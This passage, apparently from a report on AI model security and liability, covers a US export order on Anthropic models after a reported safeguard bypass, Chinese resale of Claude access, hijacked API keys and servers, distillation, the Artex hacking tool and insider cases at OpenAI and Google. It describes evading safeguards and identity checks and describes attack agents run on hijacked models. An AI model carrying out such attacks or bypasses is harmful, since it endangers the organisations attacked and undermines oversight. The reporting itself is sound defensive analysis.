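The order also covered sending the models from one foreign country to another and transferring them within a country, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Suppose Anthropic had obtained a licence for a Korean company's security team, and someone on the team had let a Chinese affiliate use the account. If using a hosted model counts as an export, the Korean company would have made an unlicensed re-export and would be the first to answer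 for it.

As the licence holder, Anthropic would be responsible for meeting the licence's conditions, except those the department had addressed to the Korean company. Anthropic would have to tell the company about those conditions in writing. It would also be in serious trouble if it learned of the sharing and kept the account open.

Carelessness and even ignorance may not excuse a party from a civil penalty for its own violation. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), decided under an older export statute, a federal appeals court held that the department could impose civil penalties without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. The current statute caps civil penalties at $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

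The government keeps any penalty, so a hospital that the Chinese affiliate attacked with the model would get none of it and would have to bring its own claim, probably in negligence. Now that Lutnick has withdrawn the order, a partner that shares its login with an ordinary foreign company would mainly be liable to Anthropic for breach of contract.

### Who lost the models, and for how long

| Users | What they lost on 12 June | When they could use it again |
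|---|---|---|
| General customers, American and foreign | Fable 5 | From 1 July |
| Approved US cyber defenders and infrastructure operators | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5 | After 30 June; Anthropic gave no date for them in that day's announcement |

According to Anthropic, no outside customer kept access to either model for the first two weeks. Its other models stayed available, presumably including Mythos Preview for partners who still had it.

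How much the shutdown hurt defenders depends largely on whether Glasswing partners went back to Mythos Preview. Partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the eight weeks to 2 June. At that rate, two weeks without any Mythos model would have delayed the discovery of about 2,500 flaws. If most partners went back to Mythos Preview, the real number was much smaller, since they had used Mythos 5 for only three days and may not have built much around it. Nobody appears to have a better estimate. Partners outside the United States probably lost the most, because the first exemption favoured American organizations. *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026) reported that South Korean agencies and companies had only just joined the programme when the order came.

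Fable 5 had far more users, and some had already started to rely on it. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to its platform. It also said that each further day of the order disrupted its product and operations, as Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* reported. Fable 5 had been on sale for only a little over three days, so a court might have doubted how much the company depended on it.

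Legion asked the court to cancel the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore ended with no payment and no ruling on whether access is an export.

Customers would have found it difficult to get money from the government in any event. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) the Supreme Court denied compensation to a company with a valuable contract to buy steel. The steel maker could not deliver because the government had requisitioned its whole output during the First World War. The court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. A customer who could not use Fable 5 because of an order to Anthropic is in a very similar position.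 The customer's other option is to claim a refund from Anthropic, which would cite its terms of service and the order it had to obey.

Anthropic apologized to customers but offered no refunds when it announced Fable 5's return. It included the model in most paid plans until 7 July, for up to half of a customer's weekly usage limit. FoxxeLabs, a small site and a weak source, reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Shut Down by US Government* (2026) that the original offer ran from 9 to 22 June. If that is right, subscribers got back about a week of the ten days they had lost. Later in July Anthropic gave some subscribers a $100 credit, but this was part of a change to its plans that Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed to competition from OpenAI.

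### The case for acting on suspicion, and Anthropic's objection

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, defended the order the day after it took effect. He said the government had told Anthropic about the bypass, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it a minor risk and refused to fix it. He also said the administration acted reluctantly, after Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer product on sale over safety. A person close to the administration told WIRED that the dispute over SK Telecom and the Amazon report had together convinced officials that they couldn't trust Anthropic to protect its models.

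There is a reasonable argument for acting before foreign access is proven. A mistaken shutdown deprives users of the model for some weeks, while a foreign intelligence service that has used the model to find flaws still knows about them after it loses access. Officials may also have evidence that they can't publish without exposing how they got it. Anthropic had publicly warned how dangerous Mythos could be in the wrong hands.

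This argument supports cutting off the suspected user much better than cutting off everyone. The White House had already got SK Telecom's access revoked just by asking. Nationality was also a poor guide to who might abuse the bypass, which would have worked just as well for an American criminal. A foreign spy could probably have found an American account to use. The order did put pressure on Anthropic to improve its classifier. Whether a request would have achieved the same depends on whether Amodei really refused, and only Sacks's side of that conversation is public in any detail.

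Anthropic objected on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no specifics, that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that no known safeguard resists every such technique. It argued that recalling a model over this kind of finding would, if applied to all developers, stop nearly every new release. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making this argument, but its later tests on weaker models support its point about this particular bypass. The tests have no bearing on the suspicion about China, which Anthropic says officials never raised in those talks.

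Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in law, with published criteria and technical evidence. Trump's executive order of 2 June had created only a voluntary process, under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not take part.

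## Resold, hijacked and copied access to AI models

Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but people there were openly buying access to them before the June order. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), published by the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 May, describes how the trade works. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, drew on informal conversations, desk research and public discussions among Chinese developers. Her account is fairly detailed, but she doesn't estimate how many people buy access this way or how much they spend.

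### The resale market in China

The sellers are middlemen whom Chinese developers call "transfer stations". A customer sends a request to the middleman's server, which forwards it to Anthropic through an account that looks legitimate and passes back the answer. The customers include professors, students, hobbyists and companies. Middlemen usually charge one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Qian found that discounts of 70% to 90% were normal and mentions prices as low as 5% of the official price.

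Some of the accounts behind these prices break Anthropic's terms without involving theft. Sellers open accounts in bulk to collect the $5 of free credit on each, buy other people's unused allowances, exploit discounts for companies and universities, or divide a $200 monthly subscription among several customers. Other sellers buy accounts with stolen credit cards, but Qian could not establish what share of accounts they buy this way.

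In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate, and in April 2026 it began asking some users for photo identification and a live selfie. According to Qian, sellers get round the identity check with forged documents or with agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass it in person. She points to an earlier black market in iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, in which a scan sold for under $30. If someone used an account verified by a recruit to commit a crime, investigators would first find the recruit.

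The buyers are often cheated too. The CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute, audited 17 of these services and found that many secretly substituted cheaper models. A model sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a test of medical questions, against about 84% for the real model.

In June 2026, some X users claimed that Chinese resellers were offering a version of Mythos. Neither Anthropic nor any news organization appears to have confirmed this. Even a genuine advertisement would be weak evidence that a reseller had Mythos, because a seller who can pass off a cheap model as Claude could just as easily call it Mythos.

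The middleman can also keep every request and answer that passes through its server, and a programmer's requests may include an employer's confidential code. Several Chinese developers claim that cheap access is a way to attract customers and that the real profit comes from selling these records. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* presents the resale of this data as established, but Qian calls it unverified. Later in her essay she writes that the data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", which is more than her evidence supports. Collections of answers from Claude Opus 4.6 circulate online with no clear source, but their makers could have gathered them in other ways.

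Resale makes a developer's records much less useful. Anthropic still receives each request and can refuse it, but it sees the middleman's account and location instead of the customer's. If Anthropic closes the account, the seller can replace it within hours. Qian argues that a terrorist could hide in the same way, which is plausible, although she gives no example.

All of this concerns models on general sale. A false identity would be less useful for getting access to a restricted model, because Anthropic and OpenAI vet the organizations that receive one. A thief would do better to take over the account of someone the companies have already approved.

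### Hijacked accounts and servers

Many programs connect to a model with an *API key*, a long password that the provider uses to identify which customer to charge. Whoever has the key can use the model at that customer's expense. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes how malware collects these keys, and the tokens that keep users logged in, from infected computers, and how criminals trade them.

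Other companies run a freely available model on their own server and forget to protect it. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found an attacker using one such server in June 2026 to run a hacking tool that queried the model hundreds of times per attack. Some hijackers sell the access to others. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* traced one campaign to a commercial marketplace.

In the summer of 2026, Symantec, another security company, studied hijackers by running a decoy server that looked like an AI service with no password. The server received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most of the senders were checking what the server offered, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed settings files.

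One group sent the decoy the full instructions for an attack agent, evidently expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Symantec's researchers stressed that the hijacked model would plan and direct the attack, whereas earlier hijackers had mostly wanted a chatbot. The owner of the model would pay for the computing, and the provider would have no account in the attackers' name to ban.

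Like Symantec, Zenity Labs has seen this. Its *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes three other operators who tried to run hacking tools on its decoys between March and May.

Decoys are good evidence of what attackers want and how quickly they find a target, but poor evidence of damage. Symantec's decoy recorded the agent's instructions without following them, so the instructions did no harm, and Symantec could not see whether the same group had found a real model elsewhere. The 127,000 requests could also have come from far fewer attackers, because one attacker with a scanning program can send thousands.

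Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a similar experiment, in which a decoy received more than 113,000 requests in a month, 23% of them probes for AI systems or attempts to exploit them. The decoy recorded 175 active attempts to hijack the model in the last week. At that rate, it would have recorded about 750 in the month, or less than 1% of all requests.

Amazon's much larger network of decoys recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Attempts against other technology rose by about 80%. AI systems have become a more popular target, but these figures don't show that nine times as many companies suffered a break-in.

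In June 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately leaked, as a decoy, a key to an Amazon account with access to Claude and other models. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that hijackers eventually sent more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Nearly all were for sexual role play, which suggested that someone was reselling the access as a chatbot. A small share involved child sexual abuse. Amazon warned Permiso about the leaked key on the first day and restricted it on 1 August. The heavy use began about 40 days after the leak, so the restrictions apparently didn't stop it.

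By October 2026 attackers were using stolen keys to steal more keys. Amazon's decoys captured the working records of AI agents that had spent a month breaking into exposed AI applications, testing the keys they found and adding the valid ones to a shared pool. The attackers used this pool to pay for the model that ran the agents, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. The records named hundreds of targets, which is closer to a list of victims than anything Symantec could collect. But Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily breached every target, and it published its findings partly so that organizations could check for themselves.

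### Who gets the bill

The account holder is usually the first to pay. Amazon's standard agreement makes customers responsible for whatever happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, unless Amazon caused it by breaching the agreement. Sysdig calculated in 2024 that a thief who used a stolen cloud account to its limits could run up more than $46,000 in charges a day. That is a worst case, and cloud companies sometimes forgive part of the bill, but a small business might not notice the theft for several days. The owner of an unprotected server instead pays for the electricity and loses computing time.

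The account holder might also have to pay the people whom the thief attacks. Someone who publishes a key by mistake is in much the same position as the woman who left her key in the car. But the victim would have trouble proving causation. An attacker with a pool of stolen keys would have used another one, so the attack would probably have happened anyway. No such lawsuit has come to light.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had collected its customers' keys, used them to get into its Azure OpenAI service, bypassed the safeguards and sold the access with instructions for making harmful images. The images included sexual ones of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (which prohibits bypassing technical locks on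 copyrighted work) and federal racketeering law. It calls the network Storm-2139.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It said it had also identified two members in Illinois and Florida but was withholding their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

The court had already let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Microsoft said the seizure disrupted the group and led some members to blame each other. It also said it was preparing to refer the matter to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. It does not appear to have announced any payment of damages or criminal conviction. Because the named defendants were spread over four countries, an order to shut down their website was probably worth more to Microsoft than an award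 of money would have been. The order did not compensate the customers whose keys the group had used.

### Distillation

Developers routinely use distillation, which means training one model on a stronger one's answers, to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build a competitor.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to look like an ordinary customer's.

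The resale market seems to have helped hide the distillation. Anthropic said that one network of middlemen ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House, which issued a similar warning in April, treat such networks as tools of a few laboratories when most of their customers just want cheap access. The same network can serve both laboratories and these customers. If it does, the number of accounts is a poor measure of how much distillation took place, and the number of exchanges is a better one.

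DeepSeek's own results suggest how useful such a collection might be. Its January 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports that training several smaller models on about 800,000 examples made with R1 greatly improved their reasoning. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number, while DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. A well-chosen set of 150,000 could still be useful, but it seems unlikely to account for much of DeepSeek's progress. Anthropic has not shown publicly how much any of the three models improved as a result.

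DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax do not appear to have answered the accusation in public. Some critics called Anthropic hypocritical because AI developers train their models on copyrighted work without permission, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Others thought Anthropic wanted tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors. These criticisms affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but they don't contradict its figures, which only Anthropic can check in full.

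Anthropic's direct loss of revenue was probably small. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would have cost about $400,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's output price of $25 per million tokens. The answers could be worth far more to a competitor, but a court would need evidence of what the competitor gained. Anthropic also argued that copied models lack its safeguards, so the public could be at risk. No lawsuit by Anthropic against the three companies has come to light.

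These accusations predate Mythos. Copying a restricted model this way would be harder. A developer that serves about 200 approved organizations should notice millions of unexplained requests, or thousands of new accounts, much sooner than one with millions of customers.

### Artex and the breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times, citing US officials, reported that hackers with ties to China had probably used an AI hacking tool called Artex to get into several US government systems, including ones used by the CIA and the FBI (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). No public evidence suggests that the case involved the theft of a restricted model.

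Artex is a free program that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026 for authorized security testing. It directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in but has no model of its own, so its user has to connect one, such as Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or one of several Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* summarizes the Times report at some length but names no model. No official has said publicly how the hackers got access to one.

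The best clue to which model the hackers used is general evidence about attackers who use Artex. The FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common, especially DeepSeek's Flash models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026). They were cheap and capable, and they showed no obvious safeguards when the user described the work as security testing. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so nobody has to steal them. If the hackers used a DeepSeek model, no developer had lost control of its model. But a state-backed group may choose its tools differently from the average criminal.

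Even the use of Artex is less certain for some agencies than the headlines suggest. Only some of the officials and experts linked Artex to the breaches at the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department, according to Dnews' *NYT*, a Greek account of the Times report. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that an FBI alert of 13 November about Artex did not mention the agency breaches. An official told the Associated Press that the CIA system was unclassified. China denies involvement.

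Other attackers did connect Artex to American models. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that a suspect probably based in China had used it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack South Korean banks (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*). About 67,000 people had personal information stolen. Since Anthropic does not serve China, the suspect may have used a reseller, but CrowdStrike's published findings do not establish whether this happened. The agents in Amazon's October investigation also ran on Artex, and they used stolen keys.

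Estimates of the damage vary widely because some include attempted break-ins and others count only successful ones. In October hackers used Artex to attack customers of ConnectWise, a backup software company. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack gave them access to more than 2,250 organizations' systems. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) describes the 2,250 as attempts and says that the security company Huntress confirmed at least 162 break-ins. Only confirmed break-ins would count in a claim for compensation.

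South Korean police have arrested seven people over a separate series of attacks, mostly using Artex, on more than 90 organizations. The attackers took about 8.2 million records. The engineer who wrote Artex denied responsibility for crimes committed with it and withdrew the program on 8 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Other people had already copied it, and a month later researchers could still find more than 1,600 installations exposed to the internet.

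## Insiders at OpenAI and Google

Employees don't need to get hold of somebody else's account, as resellers and hijackers do. They already have their own, along with a badge, access to internal documents and colleagues who will answer questions. The contractor in the Mythos incident had some of the same advantages, but no prosecutor has announced charges over that incident. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco have charged Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, and Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. Prosecutors have not accused either man of taking a model's weights.

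### The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recording device, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI's leaders used the room for meetings and for briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). On 9 October, federal agents arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

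National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* summarizes the evidence in the criminal complaint. Investigators believe someone planted the device around 28 September. Alfozan had no permission to enter the room, but surveillance footage allegedly shows him near it several times, then going in on 5 October and checking behind the television. Later that day security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had allegedly left unattended. His wife's chatbot account, which investigators say shared several identifiers with his own, allegedly contained questions about building and hiding a recorder. The footage and the bag seem to be the strongest evidence. To rely on the chatbot questions, prosecutors would have to persuade the jury that he typed them.

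Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Prosecutors must prove that he acted intentionally. They don't have to prove his motive, or that he recorded anything valuable or passed anything on. That makes their job easier, because the device's contents were encrypted and nobody has said publicly whether investigators have read them, as Constantin (2026) noted in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*.

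Prosecutors have also described links to Saudi Arabia. Alfozan, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets there for 12 October. According to a court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for a new AI company. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Job talks and a flight home are lawful and would fit a planned change of employer as well as espionage. The complaint does not allege that the Saudi government directed him, and his lawyer denies any foreign plot.

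OpenAI said that, at the time, it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Some news reports overstated this as a claim that he took none of them. The statement also doesn't cover what people said in the room. If executives discussed how a model works or how OpenAI protects it, a recording would contain technical secrets. The publicly known damage so far is the cost and disruption of an investigation.

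The people recorded might also have a claim. Under federal wiretap law, people can sue anyone who illegally intercepts their conversations. They can recover either their losses plus the interceptor's profits or a fixed sum, usually $10,000, whichever is greater. A visiting official could therefore claim without proving a financial loss, but would have to show that the device had captured their conversation.

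Judge Vince Chhabria has set the trial for 20 January 2027. At a hearing in November, he said he was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). Prosecutors were contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Anthropic's Claude.

### What Ding took from Google

Chhabria also tried the case of Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's specialized AI chips, the network cards that connect its machines, and the software that makes thousands of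 chips work together as one supercomputer. A competitor with enough money and engineers could have used them to design a system for training large models.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company, Rongshu, and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge to make him appear to be at work while he was promoting Zhisuan in China. In December 2023 he downloaded the documents to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned. After a tip from Google, FBI agents raided his home in January 2024, about 19 months after he began copying documents.

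No public evidence shows that anyone else used the documents. Ding's lawyer said that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge also found that Ding had never used them to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his company off the ground.

### Theft for a company and theft for a state

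Prosecutors charged Ding under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects *trade secrets*. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The act creates two main offences.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The thief intends an economic benefit for someone other than the owner | The thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one |
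| Injury to the owner | The thief intends it or knows it will follow | Prosecutors need not prove it |
| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
| Largest fine per count for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Largest fine per count for an organization | $5 million, or three times the secret's value to it if that is more | $10 million, or three times the secret's value to it if that is more |

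The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August Chhabria acquitted him of economic espionage but left the theft convictions in place. The espionage charges depended on Ding's state of mind while he was copying the files, but the best evidence of a link to the Chinese state came from several months later. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent programme, writing that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing power. At a hearing in May, Courthouse News reported, the prosecutor argued that a rational juror could infer from such contacts that Ding already had the plan in mind months earlier. Chhabria answered that it was "too great a leap" to conclude from them what Ding had intended in the spring of 2023.

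The prosecutor's argument was reasonable, and the jurors had accepted the government's case unanimously. But Chhabria thought even the later evidence showed only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). In an earlier ruling he had accepted that intending to provide services directly to government entities could satisfy the charge. So even after this acquittal, someone who steals a secret to sell it to a state can probably still be convicted of economic espionage, but prosecutors need evidence that the thief had that buyer in mind at the time of the theft.

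Such evidence is hard to get when the government concerned has no reason to cooperate. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against a Chinese state-owned company (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*). Ordinary theft is easier to prove, and prosecutors charged an insider at the hacking-tool maker Trenchant with it for selling the company's exploits to a Russian broker.

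The act does not clearly cover an employee who publishes a model's weights for free out of conviction. The weights would very probably be a trade secret, but ordinary theft requires an intention to benefit someone economically. Prosecutors would argue that the employee knew companies would save money by using the weights, and the defence would reply that knowing this is not the same as intending it. Such a leak could do at least as much harm as a sale, because anyone could download the file.

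### Why the court put the loss so low

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the probation office for at most six months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Ding's lawyers wanted three months of home confinement.

Much of that gap came from the value of what he took. Federal guidelines recommend a range of prison terms that rises with the financial loss. Courts use the greater of the *actual loss* and the *intended loss*, which is the financial harm the offender purposely tried to cause. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he had intended any, as MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports. They said the proper range was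 therefore zero to six months.

NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Chhabria said that range did not fully reflect how serious the crime was, so he evidently used it. A range that low fits only a loss of little or nothing. He seems to have accepted the defence's argument about money and then given a longer sentence for other reasons, including deterrence. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", although 12 days earlier he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

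Ding must also pay Google a little over $189,000 in restitution. Reports disagree on whether his fine was $2,500 or $25,000. If Google suffered no other loss, the restitution presumably covers Google's expenses in helping the investigation and prosecution. The Supreme Court held in *Lagos v. United States* (2018) that federal law does not count the cost of a company's own private investigation among those expenses.

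There are three common ways to value a stolen secret. Suppose a company spent $3 million developing a program that finds weaknesses in hospital networks, and a competitor would pay $500,000 for a licence. An employee steals the program and sells it for $50,000 to a criminal, who uses it to shut down several hospitals. The hospitals lose $20 million.

The *development cost* is $3 million. This is roughly what the thief avoided spending, but it overstates the company's loss, since the company still has the program. The *market price* is $500,000, which is a good measure only if the owner would have sold a licence. A developer that restricts a model because it is dangerous would not license it to a criminal at any price. The *taker's gain* is $50,000, which can understate how serious the theft was, because it depends on how well the thief profits from the program.

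None of these figures includes the hospitals' $20 million, because all three measure what the secret was worth to its owner, a buyer or the thief. A civil suit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would also leave it out, because only the owner can sue, for its own loss, the taker's gain or a reasonable royalty. In a criminal case the hospitals could ask for restitution as victims, but they would have to show that the theft itself directly and proximately harmed them. A court might well refuse, because the thief sold the program and someone else carried out the attack.

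Restitution can be small even when the secret concerns public safety. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole technology for detecting nuclear missile launches, received 46 months in prison but had to pay only $77,408 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Law360's *Recent Trade Secret Cases Show Sentencing Disparities* describes a former biotech executive who received a year and a day in a case involving more than $101 million. That sentence was two days longer than Ding's, which was based on almost no loss.

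Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. His lawyers had already told the court that Zhisuan was defunct, so the sanctions probably did that company very little harm.

### The warnings inside OpenAI

After OpenAI disclosed the recorder, several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised, in an investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been complaining to OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of those who complained concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

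They complained mainly that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, widely used services for sharing code and messages. Three of the people said OpenAI had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models.

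OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show that the programme is working. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. If this is right, the complaints concern technical secrets more than theft of a model.

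The people who spoke to Reuters were anonymous and may have had grievances, but two intrusions lend their account some support. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which would mean that any employee could see the stolen details. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, gave some board members a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In July 2026 three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the shared repository, according to Hacktron. OpenAI thanked them and said it had acted to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

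One of the sources said that in August OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". By the time it moved the engineers, the company had heard these complaints for almost four years.

### When an employer has to pay

Suppose an OpenAI employee sold a restricted model to criminals, who used it to attack a hospital. The hospital could argue that OpenAI must answer for the employee's crime, or that OpenAI itself was careless.

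The first argument relies on *vicarious liability*, which makes an employer pay for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It would probably fail, because an employee who steals from the company is not doing the company's work. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the California Supreme Court held that a hospital was not vicariously liable for a technician's sexual assault of a patient during an examination, even though his job had given him the opportunity.

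A British case is closer on its facts. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, had a grudge against the company and published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues. Thousands of them sued, and in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because Skelton had been pursuing a personal vendetta. American courts don't have to follow that decision, but much the same reasoning would apply to an engineer who stole a model for money.

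The hospital would do better to argue that OpenAI had been careless. It could claim *negligent hiring or supervision*, which in California requires the victim to show that the employer knew, or should have known, that the employee was unfit and posed a particular risk to others. General complaints about access to code would not prove this, because they aren't about any particular employee. No public information suggests that OpenAI had reason to suspect Alfozan before it found the recorder.

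OpenAI's staff found the second device on 5 October, and the company dismissed Alfozan on 9 October. An employer can have good reasons to wait, such as letting the FBI gather evidence. But if it left a suspect's access to a restricted model open while it waited, and the suspect copied the model, it would have difficulty defending that decision.

The other version of the claim concerns the access rules themselves, and the warnings would matter a great deal to it. A hospital's lawyers could use internal memos to show that OpenAI had foreseen theft by an insider and that its own staff had recommended narrower access. They would still need to connect the warnings to the theft, because complaints about the shared code repository would prove little if the employee had copied the weights from a well-protected system. The hospital would also have to show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to a stranger.

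OpenAI's later improvements would be much less useful to the hospital as evidence. Federal and California rules generally prevent a plaintiff from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs. These rules don't cover written warnings from before the injury, so a cautious company lawyer might want staff to write fewer of them, which would be bad for security.

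Loose access controls can also help the thief, because information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it. According to Bloomberg Government, Ding's lawyer argued that the documents Ding took did not meet the legal definition, but the jury disagreed. A developer with weaker controls than Google's could lose that argument against its own employee, and a hospital could then use the same evidence against the developer.

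## Theft of a model's weights: how the damage would be estimated

No theft of a restricted model's weights is publicly known, so any figure for the damage has to be an estimate. It would be based on what happened when other models leaked, who could steal a restricted model now, and how soon free models would match the stolen one.

### Whether it has happened

The International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. A year later, this still seems true of the leading developers, but not of the whole industry.

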